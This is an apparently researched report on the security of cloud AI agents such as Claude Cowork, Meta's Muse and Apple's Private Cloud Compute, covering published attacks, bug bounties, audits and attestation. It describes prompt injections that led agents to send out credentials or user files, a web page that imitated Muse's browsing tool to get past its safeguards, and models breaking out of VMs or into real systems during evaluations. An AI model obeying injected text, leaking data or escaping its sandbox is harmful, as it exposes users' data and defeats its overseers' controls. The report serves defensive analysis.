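The Mac finding is also hard to reconcile with the published design. In its May account, Anthropic wrote that Cowork's original VM had access to the user's chosen folder and one settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". Perhaps Anthropic later changed the design, or the description was true only for an agent without administrator rights in the VM. Either way, someone who read the description would have expected the Mac's other files to be out of reach.

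None of these reports is a good guide to Cowork as most people now use it. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* states that sessions run on Anthropic's servers by default. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on their own devices before 6 October 2026 still run locally. A cloud session has no permanent connection to the user's disk and requests local files through the desktop application. This blocks the attack route used on the Mac but makes the desktop application's permission checks more important. The earlier attacks did not test how those checks handle requests from cloud sessions.

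Local Cowork also differed from Duet in where its browser ran. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found that the agent used the user's own Chrome, outside the VM and with her existing logins, while Duet has a separate browser in the cloud. So the browser's location can't be assumed to be the same across Anthropic's agents.

### Anthropic's account of its own failures

Companies know about failures that outsiders never see. Anthropic described several in May 2026, and its account is useful partly because some of it is unflattering to the company.

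Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of its permission prompts. To reduce the number of prompts, Anthropic put the agent in a sandbox where it could do more without asking. This removed 84% of them, so each remaining prompt has a better chance of getting the user's attention.

Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching the whole task. Watching is harder when a cloud agent works overnight.

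The 93% figure comes from programmers, many of whom were approving routine commands, so it does not estimate how often Duet's users will approve payments, which are rarer and more obviously serious. Anthropic decided that office workers could not be expected to judge technical commands, so Cowork needed firm limits that did not depend on their judgement. The same lesson probably applies to a consumer agent, which has the same kind of user.

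In one internal exercise, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt that looked like an ordinary work request. The employee ran it in Claude Code, and Claude followed an instruction in the prompt to send secret credentials to an outside server. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude complied 24 times. The test used only one prompt, so 96% isn't a general failure rate. But the result shows why Anthropic relies on limits on file access and outgoing traffic when the harmful instruction comes from the user.

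Such limits can fail too. Cowork could send data only to approved sites, which had to include Anthropic's own API. In January, the security company PromptArmor found that a malicious file could make Cowork upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). In May, Anthropic described what appears to be the same attack, writing, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The filter had checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it.

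Anthropic added a proxy inside the VM that accepts only requests made with that session's own token. Its servers could not do this filtering because they cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's. In April, Pluto Security examined Managed Agents and found the same API among the six destinations that Anthropic adds to a user's list. It does not report testing whether documents could leave through that API, so this is an obvious question to ask about any Anthropic agent.

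Most of the outside findings fit Anthropic's own experience, in which standard isolation tools held and the code written around them failed. Armadin exploited Anthropic's Windows service and did not need to break Microsoft's hypervisor. Lisichkin found a way around Google's sandbox. The Mac attack is a partial exception, because it began with a flaw in the Linux kernel, which thousands of engineers have examined. In August, Dinaburg (2026) reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber had broken out of an ordinary VM on his Linux computer, eventually through previously unknown flaws, so earlier confidence in VM isolation needs new evidence to support it.

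### Test environments that were not isolated

All the attacks so far involved a flaw in a product. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a simpler failure, in which the isolation everyone relied on was missing.

Anthropic tests how well its models can break into computers by giving them practice targets in closed environments, some of which belong to Irregular, an outside company. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet and neither company knew, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six test runs, Claude broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. In the worst case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

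The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. Anthropic had started looking because OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw. Claude didn't need to exploit a flaw, because the path was already open. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The six runs were about one in 23,500 of these, which helps explain how the mistake lasted so long. An environment with an open connection looks just like a sealed one until something uses the connection. Trying to connect before each test would have revealed the problem.

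The incident shows that a competent developer can honestly describe a configuration that does not exist. Anthropic was itself misinformed, whereas readers of a security description usually worry that the company is exaggerating. An outsider who had asked Anthropic in May whether the test environments were offline would presumably have been told that they were. The incident is not evidence that Duet's network controls are missing, because the environments belonged to another company and existed for testing, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

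A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admitted that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now says that before every evaluation, evaluators should verify this configuration and ask the model under test to look for a way out. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations for similar problems. In those that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox. It did find configuration mistakes that models had exploited, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

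### What to ask about an untested agent

These cases suggest where a new cloud agent is most likely to be weak, and each can be turned into a question for the company:

| What happened in a similar system | What to ask about a new agent |
|---|---|
| Antigravity ran a built-in tool before its security checks | Which tools can run without passing through the checks? |
| Cowork sent documents to an attacker's account on an approved site | Does the egress control check the receiving account as well as the site? |
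| Cowork's Windows service accepted commands that switched off network limits | Which programs can change the limits, and who can give those programs commands? |
| Cowork on the Mac exposed other files once the agent controlled its VM | Which controls still hold if the agent has full control of its VM? |
| Managed Agents had permissive defaults and unlisted destinations | What are the default settings, and where can the agent send data under them? |
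| Irregular's test environment had internet access that nobody had noticed | How does the company check the running system, and how often? |

Outsiders could reasonably ask Anthropic these questions about Duet, and the company could answer most of them without helping an attacker. Its answers would give testers specific claims to check once they have access. If it refuses to answer a question, the control may still exist, since the company may have other reasons to keep quiet.

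An outsider cannot determine from these cases whether Duet, Spark or any other untested agent is secure. Even a rough probability cannot be estimated, because nobody knows how many similar systems researchers have attacked without success. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, and Pluto Security's list of controls that held is unusual. Anthropic appears in these cases more than other companies partly because outsiders can examine several of its products and it has published its own mistakes. A company with fewer known flaws may have built a safer agent, or it may have given people less opportunity to find flaws.

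## Meta's Muse: the published design and what testers found

Outsiders had more opportunity to find flaws in Meta's Muse than in most new agents. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, and on the same day it published a long account of the agent's security and opened its bug bounty to anyone. By late November, enough people had attacked the product that a reader could check each of Meta's main claims.

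### The claims in Meta's launch post

Sheasha, the Meta vice-president who wrote the account, says each user gets a dedicated VM, which stores the user's data and the credentials for every service the user connects. A limited amount of data leaves the VM so that the model can process it and Meta can monitor the service.

The agent runs in a container inside the VM, along with its tools and the user's files, while the credentials and security services are outside the container. An administrator inside the container has only an ordinary user's privileges outside it, so an attacker who takes over the container does not automatically control the VM. Meta also blocks some system calls (requests that programs make to the kernel), so an attacker has fewer ways to reach a flaw in the kernel.

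Sheasha claims that the agent does not see real credentials. Mathrubhumi reports that it works with surrogate tokens while the real secrets stay in encrypted vaults. Sheasha also claims that every interaction with the outside world runs through Sentinel, a process the agent cannot override. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks outgoing traffic against existing policies and asks the user for approval if none applies. As in Duet, the request goes straight to the user instead of through the model.

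Sheasha acknowledges that Muse will still make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads, so Meta designed the system to limit the damage from a hijacked agent. A Meta executive said that company policy bars staff from looking at users' Muse data but admitted that they technically could. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers an earlier model in the same family, describes that model as susceptible to prompt injection when it acts as an agent.

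Meta's central promise is therefore about what happens after a prompt injection succeeds. A tester can check this promise by starting with a hijacked agent and seeing what the agent can do.

### Failures before launch

The earliest known failure came about four months before launch, when Muse's bug bounty was still private. A researcher gained access to conversations and tokens on VMs that Meta's employees and engineers were using to test the agent. Meta paid $300,000 for the report, its largest award for Muse, and disclosed the flaw on 2 November, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*.

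Authentication, the layer that checks who is making a request, failed. One service trusted any request that carried a label added by a program on the same machine. This was safe as long as only local requests could carry the label. Then Meta moved the system to a setup with an extra proxy, and requests from outside also arrived with the label. Meta shut down the service, fixed the flaw and stopped trusting local requests by default.

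The researcher reached data on several people's machines without breaking the hypervisor or misleading the model. Strong isolation between VMs doesn't help if the service in front of them lets an unauthorized user into each one. eWEEK notes that Meta has not disclosed how many test machines the flaw exposed, what access the tokens gave, or whether it revoked them.

Meta runs Muse's VMs on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that acts as a hypervisor. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reported that Meta's engineers found several flaws in the weeks before launch that could let code escape from a VM. At least one could have allowed an ordinary Muse user to reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media, had seen internal posts and security documents and spoken to an anonymous source at Meta.

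He also linked at least one of the flaws to a KVM exploit that became known in July. Punto Informatico's *Muse usciva dalla macchina virtuale prima del lancio* identifies it as Januscape. Many companies rely on KVM, and attackers and researchers have studied it for years, so this is another exception to the pattern in which standard isolation tools hold and custom code fails.

Three Meta executives described the response in an internal post on 18 September. Meta had started a hardening push on 27 August because of a "sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" and wider concern about agents. The teams reduced what agents could reach and restricted which network destinations the servers running them could contact. The second measure suggests that those servers could previously contact more of Meta's network than they needed to. Multiplayer.it's *Corsa contro il tempo per un bug da 300.000 dollari*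 cites security researcher Patrick Wardle, who said a break from a user's VM into Meta's production systems could have much wider consequences than an ordinary app flaw.

Meta probably had not finished the hardening when Muse launched, although Koebler presents the flaws as fixed before then. Muse launched 12 days after the hardening push began, and the executives wrote that the push lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Meta may have fixed the known escapes first and spent the remaining time on extra protection.

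The anonymous source was harsher, saying that Meta rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the launch and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This is one employee's account, and the internal post confirms the escapes and the push but not that the fixes were poor.

### September and October

On 21 September, Wardle showed that malicious software on a Mac could take over Muse through its desktop app. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) explains that the software could redirect what the user dictated, add instructions that Muse would trust, and capture the token that signs the user in to Muse. The failure was in the app on the user's computer, and Wardle did not show any break in Meta's cloud isolation.

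As in Armadin's attack on Claude Cowork, the attacker must already be running code as the user, but here the attacker gains much more. macOS normally prevents one app from reading another app's files or using its microphone, which limits ordinary malware, whereas Muse may have the user's permission to work across her files, email and calendar. The captured token also works on her other devices. Wardle used it to make Muse on his own iPhone report its exact location. In his tests Muse drafted messages but did not send them, so some limit on its actions seems to have remained.

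Wardle published without telling Meta first, because he wanted users to understand the risk and thought publicity was often the fastest way to get a fix. Meta fixed the flaw and called the risk low. That rating is probably fair for a user whose Mac is not already compromised. However, Wardle told The Hacker News that a remote attacker could get the necessary access by tricking a user into running a single command.

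Four days later, The Information reported another flaw, which an outside researcher had submitted to the bug bounty. It could have given an attacker access to a user's VM, including her emails and files, according to *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Meta first gave the flaw the third-highest rating on a five-level severity scale. A spokesperson later said this was a mistake and that Meta had lowered the rating by one level.

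In this attack, the user had to ask Muse to process a link to a malicious page and then click "allow" on a notice containing a security warning, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. The user's approval was therefore the layer that failed. Requiring a click makes the attack harder, but a person who has just asked for a summary of a page has an obvious reason to allow it. According to both reports, Meta responded with a clearer warning. Fewer people may click "allow" as a result, but users still have to decide without being able to inspect the page.

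In October, the security firm Claroc found about 6,800 shared Muse conversations that strangers could open. Users had created links to send to particular people. Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* explains that each link contained the conversation's title and appeared in public records of internet addresses. Random characters in the links made them hard to guess but gave no protection once the full addresses were on a public list. Most of the conversations contained nothing sensitive, but Claroc found a small-business loan application and a bank's fraud alert with partial account details.

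The failure was in the sharing feature, which gave readers access without a login. The conversations would have been exposed even if the VM, the credential vault and Sentinel had all worked perfectly. Punto Informatico's *Meta Muse svela dati personali nelle chat condivise* reports that Claroc contacted Meta at the start of October and never received a reply, and that Muse's documentation described the behaviour as intended. Meta told Ars Technica that it had paused the feature while it considered changes. Claroc then tried a sample of the links it had used before and could no longer open them.

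Meta's November disclosure added four smaller awards. Two researchers earned $90,000 each. One used a web page that imitated messages from Muse's own browsing tool to get the agent to take actions its safeguards should have blocked. The other found a way to get one-time passcodes in emails past the filter that hides them from the agent. Meta also paid $50,000 for a flaw in the Android app that might have exposed its credentials to a malicious app, and $1,000 for a flaw in the Mac app's updater that required access to the computer. Meta says it has fixed all four.

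The passcode finding qualifies the claim about credentials. A one-time code in an email is also a credential, but it arrives as ordinary text in an inbox the agent is allowed to read. A vault cannot hold it, so Meta has to filter it out, and such a filter can miss codes.

### NebuSec's attack in November

The security firm NebuSec published the most serious findings on 20 November. Its attack began when the agent opened a malicious web page, so the attacker needed no account, no software on the user's devices and no approval from the user. Meta said it had designed Muse with this kind of attacker in mind.

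The attack used three flaws. Muse uses a browser inside the VM to produce PDFs and other documents, and a flaw there let NebuSec run its own code in the agent's container. A weakness in how Sentinel handles outgoing requests then let that code send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server without an approval request appearing. Finally, a flaw in the VM's Linux kernel let NebuSec leave the container and take full control of the VM. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that this control extended to the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel.

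NebuSec didn't need the kernel flaw to steal the conversations. The conversations were in the part of the VM where the agent works, so only Sentinel could have stopped them from getting out. The Sentinel weakness therefore matters on its own, because an attacker who couldn't break the kernel would still have obtained much of what a user tells her agent.

NebuSec could also alter the memories and the conversation history. Meta can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but the fix does not correct a false memory that an attacker has already planted. Muse could keep relying on that memory in later tasks until somebody noticed.

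According to The Hacker News, NebuSec said that each of Muse's controls worked as designed and the attack still succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with a gate for all outgoing traffic. One of Sentinel's policies may have been too generous and allowed the traffic, or the traffic may have taken a form that Sentinel did not check properly, which would be an implementation error. Each would need a different fix, and if the policies were the cause, fixing this one attack might leave others possible.

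NebuSec says that Meta fixed everything before publication. Meta has neither confirmed the fixes nor commented. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that no real attacks using the flaws are known, but NebuSec does not say whether anyone had accessed users' data before the fixes.

### Why the outer boundary has only weak support

NebuSec did not reach the physical server under the VM or any other user's machine. That could be evidence that Meta's outer boundary is strong, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely NebuSec was to demonstrate an escape if one was possible.

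Let *q* be the probability, before anyone saw NebuSec's report, that the boundary contained a flaw that allows an escape. Let *r* be the probability that NebuSec would have found and published an escape if such a flaw existed. Once the report appears without one, the probability of a flaw is

*q*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *qr*).

Suppose *q* is 50%. If NebuSec had spent months attacking the hypervisor with full knowledge of Meta's setup, *r* might be 80%, and the probability of a flaw would fall to about 17%. If NebuSec hardly looked, *r* might be 10%, and the probability would fall only to about 47%.

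The second case seems closer to what happened. The published accounts state that NebuSec did not demonstrate an escape, and they describe no attempt at one. NebuSec may have had good reason not to try, since an experiment on a live server could crash other people's agents or expose their data. Most of the findings that the firm, also called Nebula Security (2026), lists on its site are flaws in other layers, namely browsers and the Linux kernel, the two kinds of software it used to take over Muse's VM. If NebuSec had found an escape that Meta had not yet fixed, it would probably have left that out of the report.

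One reason to put *r* somewhat higher is that NebuSec had full control of a VM and incentives to look for an escape. Meta offers $300,000 for an escape from a VM into its own systems, and finding one would have brought a lot of publicity to NebuSec, which sells an automated tool for finding vulnerabilities.

Meta's own engineers, however, found ways through the boundary shortly before launch. They fixed the ones they knew about, but finding several in quick succession makes it more likely that others remain. NebuSec's attack makes any remaining flaw more dangerous. Koebler described a malicious Muse user, who would start in her own VM, but an attack like NebuSec's could let a stranger who wrote a web page start inside another user's VM.

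### Meta's claims against the findings

The table compares Meta's claims with these findings. "Stands" means only that no published finding contradicts the claim for the current version.

| What Meta said | What testers found | Access they needed | Fixed? | What still stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user has an isolated VM | Before launch, a researcher read data on Meta employees' VMs | Requests from the internet | Yes, according to Meta | Stands, but Meta has not disclosed how many machines the flaw exposed |
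| Each user has an isolated VM | Before launch, Meta's engineers found escapes towards its internal systems | Use of a Muse VM | Yes, according to Koebler | Stands, with no published test showing that it holds |
| The agent's container is separate from the security services | NebuSec left the container and controlled the whole VM | A malicious page that the agent opened | Yes, according to NebuSec | False for the version NebuSec attacked |
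| The agent does not see real credentials | NebuSec reached the credential store; another researcher got passcodes past a filter | A malicious page; specially formatted text | Yes, according to NebuSec and Meta | Depends on the container for stored credentials and on a filter for passcodes |
| Everything sent out goes through Sentinel, which the agent cannot override | NebuSec sent conversations and memories out without approval | A malicious page that the agent opened | Yes, according to NebuSec | False for the version NebuSec attacked |
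| The user approves what no policy covers | A researcher could get into a VM after the user clicked "allow" | A malicious link and the user's click | Meta made the warning clearer | The request appears, but the user has to recognise the danger |
| Clients connect securely to the VM | Wardle redirected dictation and captured the sign-in token | Code already running on the user's Mac | Yes, according to Meta | Covers the connection, but not a Mac that an attacker controls |
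| The design limits the damage from an attack | NebuSec's attack stayed within one user's VM | A malicious page that the agent opened | Not applicable | Stands for other users, with weak support |

The last claim is the hardest to judge because "limits the damage" can refer to how many VMs an attacker reaches or how much of one user's data the attacker gets. The demonstrated damage stayed within one VM, but Meta keeps a user's files, conversations and credentials together in that VM, so the attacker got nearly all of that user's data.

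### Which flaws a reader could have predicted

A careful reader could have predicted the most damaging part of NebuSec's attack in September. Sheasha describes the agent's container and the security services as running on one VM, where they share a kernel, so a single serious kernel flaw would expose both the credentials and Sentinel. NebuSec had published such a flaw, called GhostLock, in July. It had been present in every major Linux distribution since 2011, and NebuSec had used it to escape from a container.

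A reader could have predicted the consequence of a kernel flaw from the design, but not whether a particular kernel contained an exploitable bug or how long an attacker would need to find one. The prediction would still have been useful because it suggests keeping the vault and Sentinel on a different machine from the agent. An attacker who took over the agent's kernel would then have another boundary to cross. However, Meta would have to run more machines and could no longer say that a user's credentials stay on her own machine.

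The leak through Sentinel was harder to foresee. A personal agent cannot request approval for every page it opens, so a reader could have asked which traffic Sentinel allows without the user's approval. But only a test, or the list of policies, would have shown that a user's whole conversation history could leak through that traffic.

The flaw that depended on a click and the two $90,000 findings were easy to predict in general terms, because users, models and filters were all known to make these kinds of mistakes.

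The authentication flaw was at the other extreme, because it lay in the implementation, and no architecture summary would mention a label that one program adds to another's requests. The check was presumably sound when an engineer wrote it, but it became unsafe when Meta changed the configuration of a different part of the system. A description written before that change would still have been accurate in every detail a reader could see, so testing again after each migration is a better defence than reading the description more closely.

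The VM escapes fall between these extremes. Anyone who reads that a company runs thousands of strangers' agents on shared servers can conclude that security depends heavily on the hypervisor. With the July exploit in the news, a reader could also have asked whether Meta had dealt with it, but she could not have known that several more flaws would follow or that Meta's servers could reach sensitive databases.

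Wardle's attack and the shared conversations show why it is important to read more than the security post. Sheasha's list of clients includes the iPhone and Android apps and the web interface but not the Mac app, so a reader might have overlooked the Mac. A reader could have predicted the sharing problem from the feature's documentation, which was public and accurate, but few people would think of that documentation as part of an agent's security design.

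### What the bounty totals show

By 2 November, Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions. The average award was nearly $19,000, but the five awards that Meta described total $531,000, or about 44% of the money paid. If Meta paid for each of the other 59 findings, those awards averaged about $11,300.

These figures show that many people looked for flaws, that Meta paid substantial sums, and that at least 64 findings gave it reason to change something. Few companies publish as much. But the number of flaws found depends on how hard people search as well as on how many exist, so 64 could be most of 80 flaws or a small part of 1,000.

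The low share of valid reports does not help in judging security either. About nine in ten submissions were rejected, but bounty programmes attract weak reports whether or not the product is secure. The rejected reports would be more informative if Meta said how many were duplicates of valid ones. Frequent duplicates would suggest that fewer flaws of that kind remain, as overlap between two teams' lists does. Monthly totals would also help, especially if valid reports became rarer while the number of people searching stayed the same.

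Meta offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user, which suggests that it does not expect hundreds of such reports, though it may be wrong. The $1,000 award for the Mac updater similarly suggests that Meta gives little weight to attackers who already have access to a user's computer, which is consistent with its response to Wardle.

Meta also reported that its classifiers now detect the web page that imitated the browsing tool, along with 100 variations of it. If the 100 were a random sample of all such variations, the rule of three would put the miss rate below about 3%, but they are all versions of one attack that Meta already knew. eWEEK adds that Meta has published no independent check of the result and no false-positive rate, the share of harmless pages that the classifiers block.

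### The case that early testing worked

Meta can argue that its testing worked. The authentication flaw was probably the worst that an outsider reported, and Meta learned of it while the machines held its own staff's data. Its engineers found the VM escapes before the public could use Muse. Meta told 404 Media that it had hardened the agent through intensive internal testing and the bug bounty, and that this work continues. Koebler himself writes that such a push is not necessarily unusual before a major launch.

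The argument is strong for those two flaws. If Meta had not invited outsiders to test early, the authentication flaw might have reached the public product, where it would have exposed customers. A long list of repaired flaws is also partly a result of openness. The later findings support Meta in one respect too, because NebuSec and the researcher who found the "allow" flaw reported their findings, so Meta could act before the details became public.

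The argument is weaker for the flaws that testers found after launch. Sensor Tower, a market-research firm, estimated that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, and Wardle's flaw was present for nearly all of that time. Either early testing also missed the browser flaw and the Sentinel weakness, or Meta introduced them later. The kernel flaw is easier to excuse because new kernel flaws appear regularly and Meta doesn't control when, though Meta did choose to rely on that kernel to protect the credentials.

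The harm the later flaws could have done depends on how long they went unfixed. NebuSec published its findings 73 days after launch, but neither company has said publicly when NebuSec reported the flaws or when Meta fixed them. A user who connected her email in September therefore cannot tell whether her agent was exposed for a few days or for most of those 73 days.

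## What audits, certificates and attestation add

Audits and attestation can provide evidence about an agent's security without public attacks on it. An auditor can examine systems and records that the company would not publish, then issue a report or certificate for outsiders to rely on. With attestation, a user's device can do part of this checking itself, using cryptography to verify which software a remote machine is running.

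### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report covers a company's controls, the regular measures it takes against risks, such as reviewing every code change or removing employees' access when they leave. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules. The company describes a system, asserts that its controls meet the institute's criteria, and hires an accounting firm to examine that assertion. The criteria always include security, and the company can add others, such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The auditor interviews staff, reads records and takes samples, for example checking when some of the people who left during the year lost access.

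ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks there and chooses its controls. It must also justify leaving out any control on the standard's list. A certification body then audits all of this. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires under a contract that outlines the scope, from third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors are external auditors, so the company has a large say in what they examine. Their findings can still be accurate, but a reader has to check whether the agent is within the scope.

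An audit's scope can be narrow, as it is for Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Every quarter, Apple publishes a SOC 3 report, a shorter version of an audit report written for the public. Each one covers the previous 12 months of PCC's "provisioning system", the processes for setting up the servers, checking them and protecting the information on them. Apple says the auditor gives no opinion or other assurance about its AI services.

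Suppose a company had a SOC 2 report that did cover its new agent. The auditor might confirm that engineers review changes to the credential broker and that an outside firm attacks the system once a year. The agent could still follow instructions in a stranger's email to forward private messages. If the company listed resistance to prompt injection as a control, the auditor would probably check that the company had run its tests rather than try to bypass the classifier.

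An agent that launched in October cannot have a year of records for a Type 2 auditor to sample. It may still fall within the scope of an existing ISO 27001 certificate from its first day, even though the auditors last visited before it existed.

These audits can still catch the kind of mistake that has hurt AI companies. Meta's authentication flaw appeared when Meta moved Muse to a different setup, and Irregular's supposedly closed test machines had an internet connection that nobody had checked for. An auditor who asked for proof that staff check access after every migration might have found that no such procedure existed.

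### Common Criteria

Common Criteria, another international standard, applies to a product rather than a company's management. The developer must write a "security target" that lists the threats, the protections against them, and the exact version and configuration. The security target therefore includes the parts of a complete security claim that announcements of cloud agents tend to leave out. A licensed laboratory then evaluates the product against it.

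The laboratory also looks for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them. The standard grades this work by the strength of the attacker, from "basic" through "enhanced-basic" and "moderate" to "high". Evaluators rate each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The product fails if they find an attack that an attacker of the chosen grade could carry out. Readers of the certificate can therefore tell whether the product withstood something like an amateur with public documents or a team of experts with months to work. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 have no equivalent grade. Brundage and colleagues observe in their survey of auditing in other industries that active attack often assesses security better than a static checklist.

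The developer still chooses which threats to include, unless it adopts a profile others have written for that type of product. The process is also slow and applies to a fixed version, so it suits a smart card better than an agent that its provider may update every week.

Prompt injection would be awkward to grade as well. The grades are based mainly on how much effort an attack takes. A malicious email might take an afternoon to write and succeed against one user in 500. It would count as a basic attack because it takes so little effort, and an agent that ever fell for it would fail the evaluation. Every current agent might fail by that standard, so a useful scheme for agents would probably need a maximum success rate for each grade of attacker.

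### The proposed assurance levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues designed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, so auditors could reach a high AAL and still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor. The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditors get | What they could still miss | Feasible when, as estimated in January 2026 |
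|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, control over safety classifiers, a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, sample logs, safety documents, staff interviews, the power to remove every safeguard | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
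| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

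At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves and confirm that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. Only the two highest levels are meant to deal with a company that is trying to deceive its auditors.

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluations fell below this scale. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, assessments were one-off, and few covered anything beyond the model. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. UK AISI's work on ChatGPT agent had some features of AAL-2, since it lasted months and OpenAI switched off safeguards for it, but it covered only biological misuse. The employee-level access that METR's researchers received at Anthropic in October 2026 could support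 an audit above AAL-1, though the level would also depend on how much they verify for themselves.

AAL-1, the lowest level, mostly gives auditors access to a model. With only that access, they could not run code inside a cloud agent's VM or read the source code of its credential broker. A good penetration test would be better evidence about isolation, even though it isn't an audit of the company. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors would be likely to notice if the network rules differed from the published ones. An AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, about as much as Meta had paid in Muse bounties by early November.

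Brundage and colleagues also warn about auditors who depend on a few large clients, a danger that the failures at Enron and Wirecard showed in financial auditing. AI auditors could easily end up in the same position, because only a few companies build the most advanced AI.

### How attestation works

An auditor traditionally samples evidence of whether a company kept a written promise. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* contrasts this with a system in which the running machine supplies the evidence and the user's device decides whether to accept it. The article's example is PCC, which works roughly as follows:

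1. Apple publishes the software images for each production release and records their measurements in a public log. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the software that changes if even one bit of the software changes.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software it is loading.
3. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that the software cannot extract. The signed statement also identifies the server's public encryption key.
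4. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the public log.
5. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the request so that only that server can read it.

The last step prevents a dishonest operator from showing the device a genuine server and then passing the data to an altered one. According to Apple's 2024 announcement, as copied on the ComputerBase forum, the device releases the key to a request only to servers whose measurements match a published release.

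PCC also makes it hard to direct a chosen person's requests to a particular server, a property Apple calls non-targetability. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the device first obtains a batch of one-time tokens, then sends each request with one of them through a relay that hides the user's internet address. An attacker who had compromised one server would therefore struggle to steer a particular victim's data to it.

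### What outsiders can check in Private Cloud Compute

A measurement is only useful if people can examine the software it refers to. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that Apple opened PCC to all researchers in October 2024. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a Virtual Research Environment that runs the server software, with minor changes, in a VM on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can check the log, download each release, run it and modify it. Apple also published source code for some key components and offered bounties of up to $1,000,000, including up to $100,000 for running unattested code on a server from a privileged network position.

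These resources let outsiders test PCC far more than they can test Duet or Muse, because anyone with a suitable Mac can attack a copy of PCC without endangering other people's data.

One objection is that PCC has no reproducible builds, which would let anyone compile the source code and get exactly the software that Apple runs. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* argues that outsiders therefore cannot confirm that the published source is what runs on a server. The criticism of the source code is fair, but Apple also publishes the compiled software, which is what the measurement refers to. Researchers can reverse-engineer it, though this is much slower than reading source code.

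Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) raised a more basic objection, that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the signing keys. A company that controls the hardware and the keys might be able to approve a fake server. PCC therefore protects users better against an outside attacker or a rogue employee than against Apple itself.

Apple partly addressed this in June 2026, when it extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised will depend on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a public ledger of the hardware. But its devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so users still depend on Apple's choice.

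Apple announced the extension before it was finished. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026), Apple planned to add the full set of protections gradually over the summer, and to provide research tools and access to live servers. During that period, "PCC" did not mean the same protection everywhere.

The hardware can have flaws too. Unmitigated Risk (2026) supports confidential computing, which shields a running program from the machine's owner, but notes that its list of known vulnerabilities grows every year. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone in Google's data centres and also applies its transparency rules to the host software.

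### A server that passed the check after tampering

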